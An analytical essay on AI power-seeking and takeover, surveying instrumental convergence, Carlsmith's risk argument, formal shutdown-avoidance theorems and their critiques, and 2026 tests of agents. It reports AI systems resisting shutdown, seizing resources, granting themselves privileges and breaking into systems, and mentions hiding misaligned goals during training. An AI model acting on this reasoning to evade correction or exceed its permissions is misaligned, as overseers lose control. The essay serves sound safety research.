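# Would a Power-Seeking AI Consolidate Control over the Long Term, and What Would It Cost Humanity?

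## What does it mean for an AI to seek power and consolidate control?

An artificial intelligence seeks power when it acts to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what its assigned task requires. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and it includes money, computing hardware, political influence and the ability to stop others from switching the system off. In the extreme case, which researchers call takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs without human consent. An AI consolidates control when it turns partial or new control into control that others can no longer contest.

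The concern that a capable AI might seek power and consolidate control rests on a claim about means and ends. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave that claim its standard form.

### Final goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values the completed form, but people with very different aims all fill it out because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of most of those aims. An observer could therefore predict that a taxpayer will file without knowing that person's aims.

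Omohundro applied the same reasoning to machines. He listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his talk on the paper (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), his standard illustration is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later restated each drive as a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then the system should try to get more resources. The same form applies to resisting a change of goal, making copies of itself and improving its own algorithms.

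The conditional form shows where the reasoning can fail. Each conclusion depends on a factual clause in the middle, and if that clause is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Omohundro concedes that the argument does not apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thinks them irrelevant to most real systems.

He also draws on economics to explain why an AI would pursue any goal consistently enough for this to matter. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without becoming better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and he argues that an AI able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove them before anyone exploits them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it loses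 little by staying somewhat inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing itself.

### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily want sensible things. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a system can apply to any end. He allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but a system could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

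This thesis is about what is possible. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis therefore removes one source of reassurance but leaves open which goals the AI systems people build will have.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, generalises the tax return. Certain instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

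- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

An AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would always have a use for more computers, energy and raw material, because the digits never run out. Nothing in this goal is hostile to people, and the AI might cooperate with them for years, as long as cooperation produced the most digits. But if it came to expect that destroying humanity would produce more, its goal would give it a reason to do so.

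A goal with a natural stopping point may not keep an AI from seeking more resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has made the 32 paperclips it was supposed to make could use further resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. The example assumes that the extra checking sacrifices nothing the AI cares about and that the AI has nothing better to do.

He also limits the thesis in other ways. His argument for self-preservation assumes the agent has a goal that extends some way into the future. Trying to gather resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, and he says researchers do not yet understand how competition with other powerful agents complicates matters. There is still dispute over how wide the "wide range" of goals is, and Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the mathematical results offered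 in support of the thesis do not establish the version the risk argument depends on.

### From misalignment to catastrophe

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. An AI that pursues the intended goals badly is malfunctioning rather than misaligned, as in Carlsmith's example of a trading system that unintentionally loses money because it misjudges a share price. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a poor presentation.

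Not all misalignment involves seeking power. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid that serves two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but engineers can notice the fault and fix it. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when the engineers tried to remove it. Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because damage from a passive fault is limited by the power the system already has, whereas a power-seeking system works against the people trying to correct it.

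A machine can "plan" or "seek" in this sense without having feelings or a human kind of mind. Carlsmith's test is whether the system operates enough like an agent, which models the world and picks actions to suit its objectives, that we can predict what it does by describing it as one.

He then sets out a path to existential catastrophe by 2070 in six premises, each conditional on those before it. The percentages are the probabilities he gave them in April 2021.

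1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as research, hacking and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
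4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from roughly 1% to 40%. He raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022, and he asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. They are mainly useful for showing which premises a sceptic could reject. Someone who accepts that power is useful to almost any agent can still reject the third premise because they expect developers to learn to train out the tendency to seek it.

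One objection is that most people are intelligent planners and do not try to rule the world. Carlsmith replies that whether an agent seeks power depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are so poor, yet most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument. If an agent's conduct depends on how hard power is to get, we cannot predict what a particular AI would do just from the fact that power is generally useful.

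### Five claims that can come apart

The prediction that an AI will take lasting control at humanity's expense combines five claims: the AI seeks power; it cares about outcomes far enough ahead for lasting control to be worth having; it would rather dominate people than bargain with them; its control lasts; and people die or lose their say in what happens. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true, so showing that an AI would find power useful is not enough to support the prediction.

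**The AI seeks power.** An AI might never seek power, even if its goals reach centuries ahead and domination would serve them better than any bargain. Carlsmith imagines a version of the grid system that plans strategically but does not consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training reinforced habits of thought that steer away from them. He suspects this is hard to arrange, since the system would have to ignore plans it is able to evaluate. People might also hand such a system control piece by piece. That control could last, and people could lose their say, even though the AI never sought it.

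**It cares about outcomes far enough in the future.** *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists motivation over long time horizons as one of the conditions for concern. An AI that must win a contest ending on Friday might seize a data centre by force on Thursday, without considering negotiation, and have no use for it on Saturday. Even so, the effects of whatever it broke or set running could last long after the contest stopped mattering to it.

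**It prefers domination to a bargain.** A patient AI with many uses for power may still accept a secure share if it faces a serious risk of losing a fight. Carlsmith considers a case in which an AI has made so many backup copies that people could not destroy them all without shutting down the internet, and the two sides compromise. He doubts that the compromise would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to enlarge its share. People could then eventually lose their say even though the AI initially preferred to bargain.

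**Its control lasts.** An AI could defeat all human opposition and later lose control to a rival system or because of a fault in its own design. Bostrom allows that even a "singleton", his term for an agent or authority without significant rivals, might be unsure that it will remain stable. If the AI's control collapsed within ten years, that would not undo the deaths caused by the takeover.

**In a takeover, people die or lose their say.** An AI might seek long-term power without bargaining, gain permanent and uncontested control over the energy and matter beyond Earth, and leave people to govern themselves at home. This would be consolidation without takeover, because people would still control human affairs.

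### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

The harm to humanity can take different forms. Extinction is the death of every human being. In a mass death, very many people die, but the survivors may later regain control of their affairs. Disempowerment is people's loss of meaningful influence over their collective future, whether or not they survive. An AI could disempower people without killing anyone. For example, they might live comfortably but be unable to change its decisions through elections, strikes or revolt.

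Arguments about takeover often shift between the claim that an AI would disempower people and the claim that it would kill them. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires only disempowerment, so an AI could satisfy it without physically harming anyone. Bostrom gives two reasons an AI might kill people: they might threaten it, and their bodies contain matter it could use. Neither reason settles whether an AI that already had secure control would kill them.

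The claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction also needs its own argument. Carlsmith gives this claim a 95% probability but admits that he has not thought about it very much. His remaining doubt is about what the AI systems would do with the future, which might contain a good deal of value if, for instance, the systems were conscious and their lives went well. He adds that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be the right course for humanity, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them.

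### Discounting

To assess a harm that lasts for centuries, we have to decide how much later years should count. Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. With a continuous discount rate of r per year, something t years away keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of the weight it would have today, where e is about 2.718. At 1% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of its weight. At 3%, it keeps e^(−3), or 5%.

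Two separate reasons for applying such a rate are pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, and uncertainty about whether the benefit will arrive at all. If an AI has a constant 1% chance of being replaced each year, its chance of still being in place after a century is also 37%, so however patient it is, it has reason to discount plans that depend on its being there.

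How much an AI discounts the future helps to predict its conduct. High intelligence does not imply patience. Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit an imaginary man who cares about his pains and pleasures on every day except future Tuesdays, and observes that such a man might be irrational without being unintelligent. By the same reasoning, a very capable AI could care only about the next hour, or care equally about every century to come. A high discount rate discourages investments that use many resources now and bring benefits much later, and Bostrom lists it among the reasons a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. But if an AI launches a space probe 100 million years from now, discounting gives almost no weight today to either the probe's benefits or the resources it uses, so he concludes that exponential discounting alone would not stop an AI's expansion.

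How people discount the future affects how they judge the result, but not what the AI does. Someone who discounts at 3% a year gives the loss of self-government a century from now about a twentieth of the weight of the same loss today, while someone who rejects pure time preference discounts it only for the chance that it will not happen. An AI that cared only about the coming decade could still create conditions that people had to live under for centuries, and its indifference to those centuries would be no reason for us to ignore them.

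## Do the theorems show that most goals call for power?

Bostrom's thesis that power helps with "a wide range" of final goals is informal, and the case for expecting a takeover depends on how wide that range is. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to determine this mathematically. They describe an agent's situation precisely, consider many possible goals, and work out for how many of them gaining or keeping power is the best move. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), and most of the later theorems build on them.

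### The model

A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, regardless of how the agent got there. A reward function gives every state a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal.

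A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The optimal policy collects the largest total discounted reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and at γ = 0.99, about 90%.

Turner and colleagues fix the states and the possible moves, then ask what optimal policies have in common as the reward function varies. In their main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a region where the agent can settle in one state for good or alternate between that state and another. The right exit leads to a region where it can settle in either of two states. The agent cannot return to the junction after leaving it.

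### The formal definition of power

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals by how much reward it could collect from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the optimal policy collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is the average over reward functions, drawn from whatever distribution the researcher chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent's choices can't change the reward for the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. For example, a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1.

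Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept that state's reward. A state in the right-hand region has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards, because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher. The left-hand region falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because an agent that prefers the left-hand state where it cannot settle can be there only every other step. This limit matters more to a patient agent.

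These values depend on the distribution. If only the shutdown state ever carries a reward, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to compare states across distributions before they can say anything general.

### The two results

The theorems define "most" by relabelling reward functions, which means keeping the same reward values but shuffling which states get them. For two quantities f and g, f ≥most g means that, whichever reward function or distribution over reward functions we start from, at least as many of its relabellings make f larger than g as make g larger than f. This is a weak sense of "most", because it is satisfied even when the two counts are equal.

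We also need a precise meaning for "more options". A visit pattern records how often a policy would take the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) is the set of visit patterns open to the agent from s. It contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in F(s′) into a pattern in F(s). Turner and colleagues ignore patterns in F(s′) that no reward function would make uniquely best when making this comparison.

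Their result about power is that states with more options have more of it:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.

Their result about choices is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose that in state s the actions a and a′ lead to separate regions, that the agent can reach those regions only by taking those actions now, and that the patterns available after a contain a copy of the patterns available after a′. Write P(s, a, γ) for the probability that a is an optimal action. Then:

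P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every γ.

The proof pairs reward functions with each other. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right produces a function that makes going right better. Each left-favouring function has its own right-favouring partner, so left-favouring functions can never be in the majority. If the right-hand region also has a worthwhile option with no counterpart on the left, some right-favouring functions have no left-favouring partner, so right-favouring functions outnumber left-favouring ones.

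Turner and colleagues also prove a result that covers many more environments, for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular lasting state when others are available. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, for example, but it tends not to stay on that exact spot forever. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter one. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, including functions unrelated to the game's score.

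### A case with four outcomes

A small example shows how the counting works. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one lasting outcome, S. If it stays on, it can bring about any one of three other lasting outcomes, A, B or C. We draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability, and we make the agent very patient, so that rewards collected on the way hardly matter. Its best policy is then to head for whichever outcome has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so:

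P(shutdown is best) = 1/4, and P(staying on is best) = 3/4.

Relabelling gives the same answer. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown (S) gets the highest reward in 6 of them, or one quarter. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

The agent in this example tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is one outcome competing with several others, not because the agent dislikes it or values survival for its own sake. The probabilities express our ignorance of the agent's goal, so they change when we learn something about it. If developers reliably give S the highest reward, the probability that shutdown is best is 1. The probabilities also change if the agent is more impatient, because rewards in the first few steps then start to matter.

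### Where the results stop

Turner and colleagues show by example that an optimal agent does not necessarily seek power. Their agent can move to a position from which it can eventually reach any of three lasting outcomes, or to one from which it can reach only two of them, but sooner. If rewards are uniformly random, the positions have powers of 3/4 and 2/3. Moving to the more powerful position is optimal only a third of the time, when the best outcome is the one the agent can reach only from there. Otherwise, the agent gets to the best outcome sooner from the less powerful position.

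Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that the number of states is finite and that the agent acts optimally. They note that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems rarely behave optimally. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. From these results they conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that researchers do not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

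### What the other theorems add

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a model about resources in 2015. As Thorstad describes it in his 2024 paper on the theorems, they divide the universe into regions. A superintelligent agent distributes resources among the regions, acts in each of them, and tries to maximise their total value to it over a finite number of steps. Spending resources in a region may yield new resources. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to drain a region when the resources would produce more value elsewhere.

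This model is closer to the takeover scenario people fear, since one of its regions could be the Earth. But its conclusion depends on how much the agent cares about what happens there. An agent that puts a high value on people running their own affairs would leave the region alone, so we would still need to know how likely an AI is to be indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to what happens on Earth.

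*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its result depends on whether changing the agent's settings can redirect its decisions from one outcome to another, a property the paper calls retargetability. In one example, Pac-Man can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death best and four make survival best. In general, suppose that every setting that leads to outcome set A can be turned by n different swaps into settings that lead to outcome set B, with no overlap among the results. Then each family of relabelled settings contains at least n times as many that lead to B as lead to A.

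An agent that picks an outcome at random also meets this condition, as do various learning methods, but an agent that picks death whatever its settings does not. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train a system for many different tasks. They illustrate this with the game Montezuma's Revenge. An early learning algorithm, DQN, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can teach it to leave. A later one, Go-Explore, can find its way through the level, and changing its rewards changes where it ends up. If they are right, the absence of power-seeking in a weak system is little evidence about whether a stronger one trained the same way will seek power. They exclude systems that share human interests, and their results are less worrying for systems that we can redirect only among immediate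 actions, not final outcomes.

Neither result accounts for how training shapes a system's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by considering only goals that training has not ruled out. In the game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

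Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state where one available action shuts it down. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so the rewards in those states can be swapped without changing how well a goal fits the training. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states that it could keep revisiting, at least n times as many of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it, a share of at least n/(n + 1). With n = 3, that is three quarters, as in the four-outcome case.

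In their proof, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that each goal compatible with training is equally likely. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but other rewards repeatedly. Most importantly, they assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state, so training cannot teach it anything about the outcomes it now has to choose between. Real training would usually teach it something about them, because new situations resemble old ones and a learned goal carries over in patterned ways. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

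### Tarsney's decision trees

The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about both goals and environments. For example, a goal such as "keep this promise, whatever follows" is hard to express as a sum of rewards collected state by state. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead. The agent moves along branches, sometimes by choice and sometimes by chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the agent picks the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected value. The agent has more power at points in the tree where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

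Tarsney models our ignorance of the agent's goal by generating its values at random. His method treats all outcomes alike, allows any pattern of values, and makes it almost certain that the agent cares about something. He then asks whether such an agent would choose the more powerful of two positions (A in the table) over the less powerful one (B). The answer depends on how we define "a wider range".

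| Kind of power | What makes A more powerful than B | What the random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we relabel B's outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we relabel B's outcomes | More likely to choose A |

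These definitions cover several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have got much the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Extra money or computing power may improve the agent's chances whatever it wants, though Tarsney says this involves more idealisation.

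Gallow, a sceptic of convergent power-seeking, warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. If "power" just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. Tarsney accepts that his positive results are elementary, but he points out that they also imply that an agent almost certain to prefer position A will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to get there.

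A more serious limitation is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what the random agent will choose. Suppose there are two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

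An easily satisfied agent, which values one disaster at 0 and every other outcome at 1, expects a value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. A demanding agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So the easily satisfied agent wants the power to prevent an outcome, while the demanding agent wants the power to bring one about. We cannot say which position an agent will find more useful unless we know which kind of agent it is.

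The problem largely disappears when the power in question is absolute or close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent Tarsney considers could value any position more. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The results are therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, and least informative about one among many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want. Even an AI that could gain nearly absolute power may decline to seek it if its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice.

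This is the most defensible version of the convergence thesis, but it limits what we can infer about an AI's rise to power. A system that has to pass through many intermediate positions faces mixed choices at each one, and Tarsney's ranking often can't be used to decide them. A sufficiently far-sighted agent might accept those steps to reach the final one, but whether it would depends on its goals and patience as well as on the value of absolute power.

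### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

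More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal Realization is true of him, as is a mild form of Goal Pursuit, since he likes to be paid every month. To conclude that an AI would cause a catastrophe, we also have to show that its other concerns would be too weak to stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state may want power and still not wipe out its competitors, because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

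The defenders' best answer is that they never meant the argument to cover every agent. Carlsmith applies it to AI systems with problematic objectives, and only the chance of failure would hold back an AI that lacks Thorstad's scruples. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Both points are fair, but neither is a theorem, and the claim that an AI would lack the relevant scruples, or hold them too weakly, has to rest on evidence about how developers train AI systems.

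Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. They prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe requires one about disempowering people. He places shutdown avoidance later in that argument, where it explains why people could not easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them. It does not explain why the AI would try. The formal notion of power does not explain this either, because an agent can seek a better position from which to benefit humanity or save the whales.

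He is right about the gap, but he understates what the theorem shows. The agent in the four-outcome case doesn't need a hostile goal. A, B and C could all be harmless, and a patient agent that prefers any of them to S would still have a reason to stay on. If it stays on against its operators' wishes, it has gained freedom from correction, which is a form of power over them. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a conflict over control can arise even if the agent has no prior wish to disempower anyone. To argue that this conflict would become a catastrophe, we would also have to assume that people keep trying to switch the AI off, that it can protect itself only by controlling them, and that it values its goal enough to do so.

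### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects to the counting. Shutdown tends not to be optimal in these models because it is one state and the alternatives are many, so he suggests replacing it with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move between any two states but can never leave, and all it does is something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available outside, and Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

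In the four-outcome case, suppose we replace S with 30 Dreamland states and draw all the rewards independently as before. The best of the 33 outcomes is now in Dreamland about 91% of the time (30/33). If we accept this reasoning, the danger has an easy fix. If we reply that a clever agent would see the 30 states as much the same and value them alike, we have given up treating each state as a separate chance to be best, which is the reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely in the first place.

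A defender can best reply by specifying what counts as a different outcome. If the AI's goals concern the world outside its own computer, then all 30 Dreamland states count as one outcome for those goals, just as shutdown does. Outcomes such as curing a disease, winning a market or filling a warehouse with paperclips differ in ways that matter for many plausible goals. So few agents would choose Dreamland, and most would still avoid ordinary shutdown. The fix would also be incomplete on Thorstad's own terms, because about one agent in eleven would still prefer the outside world.

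But this reply relies on information about what AI systems are likely to care about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need almost none. The reply shows that the conclusion still holds for agents with goals about the outside world, but Thorstad is right that power-seeking does not follow from counting states alone.

### Do relabelled goals tell us about trained systems?

The relabelling argument makes an AI that accepts shutdown seem lucky, because most shuffled versions of its goal would make it resist. Thorstad replies with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make robbery the better choice, but it does not follow that he could easily have been someone who enjoys robbing old ladies. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the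 four numbers, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. This does not make him more likely to commit a crime, because that depends on how he came to have his values, and shuffling played no part in that.

The same goes for an AI if training shapes its goals systematically. Developers don't choose reward functions at random. In his earlier paper, Thorstad complained that the theorems describe what might happen if nobody used judgement in designing the system, when we want to know what will happen given that people do. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* does not measure how hard this is.

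Defenders have two better answers. Krakovna and Kramar relabel only goals that training does not separate, so their result would hold despite the objection if enough of the AI's new situation were unlike its training. The second answer does not rely on relabelling. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with misaligned goals would earn high reward by behaving well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. If so, training would strengthen the goals that motivate power-seeking rather than remove them, and the system would act on them more openly after deployment.

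Thorstad doubts that training goes so far wrong. He expects mistaken generalisation to become rarer as AI systems train on a broader range of situations. He also notes that language models already show a good grasp of ordinary morality, which makes them less likely to pursue a badly worded instruction regardless of the harm. A defender would answer that an AI can know what people disapprove of without caring about it, and that an AI hiding its goals would especially need that knowledge. Thorstad draws the same distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation in an earlier paper, where he asks for an argument that the motivation will be missing.

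Neither side can settle by proof whether trained systems will seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) rightly qualifies the theory's prediction that trained policies tend to seek power for most rewards, saying it holds "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Experiments on actual systems are needed to find out how far policies do that and what they pursue when they don't.

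### Would disempowering people keep options open?

Even if an AI would try to preserve its options, Gallow doubts that this gives it a reason to disempower humanity. He too considers agents with randomly selected desires, and he finds that rational choice produces only a few biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping present desires and towards preserving options. These are tendencies across many possible agents, so a particular agent's desires may favour the opposite choices.

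According to Thorstad, Gallow gives two reasons why an AI biased towards preserving its options might not disempower people. First, disempowering them might close off options, for example by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. Second, an AI can be biased towards preserving options without being biased towards making them as likely as possible to remain. It might prefer a choice that leaves it three plans over one that leaves it two, yet have no general tendency to remove everyone who might interfere in order to raise each plan's chance of surviving from 90% to 99%.

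The point about interaction is a much stronger argument against killing people than against controlling them. An AI that took control and left people alive could still trade with them, study them or consult them, although it would lose anything that depends on their freedom to refuse. Defenders can also point out that people who can switch an AI off can take away all its options at once, so their power matters more than an ordinary rival's.

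Whether the AI gains by reducing people's power depends on how far its aims conflict with theirs. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody lacks power as a result. When people want different things and will not defer, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. An AI whose plans people would want to veto must therefore seek power at least partly by disempowering others. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for this to future work.

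*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute about random goals. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a hindrance to the AI's plans, whatever their purpose, provided certain conditions about the AI's persistence hold. The argument concerns only the direction of the incentive, so it needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. But the paper concedes to Gallow that we can't predict what an AI will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. A chess program may have some reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, but that reason can be far too weak to justify fighting its operators today. The strength of the reason depends on how likely people are to use their veto, the drawbacks of resisting, and how much the AI cares about the games it would otherwise miss.

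## Do present AI systems seek power beyond their tasks?

The theorems don't settle whether the AI systems that developers train seek power, but by 2026 researchers had begun to measure it. Two teams counted how often AI agents overstep their tasks in controlled tests. These agents are language models that can operate a computer by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems.

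Researchers often use "power-seeking" for three different behaviors. An agent may overreach to finish a task, for example by spending money without permission. It may resist when people try to stop it or change its goal. Or it may pursue lasting control, which it would keep and use after the task is over. An AI that consolidates control has to do the third. There is plenty of evidence of overreach, some ambiguous evidence of resistance, and almost no evidence of agents pursuing lasting control, though the tests so far would have had trouble detecting that pursuit.

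### How often agents overreach

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven language models as administrators of a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Each model worked through ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Every task could be completed by legitimate means, but extra power would have been useful. For example, an agent asked to create a user account with read-only access might also give itself permanent administrator rights.

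Another language model, acting as judge, read the record of each task and looked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, unauthorised changes to the environment, and concealment. It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers overturned 11 flags, which left 40, or 1.4%. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimated rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model was above 1.6%. Gemini's figure probably overstates its power-seeking. Gemini could see the names of later tasks in its queue, and it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them. This went beyond the assignment, but it looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power.

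*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests AI agents on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent may scale services down or request an extension, but it also has a tool for taking another team's credits, a step that normally requires the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use a more privileged account, override a maintenance pause or disable the controls that will shut down a machine. A program checked the state of the computer to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the results did not depend on a judge's reading of the agent's intentions.

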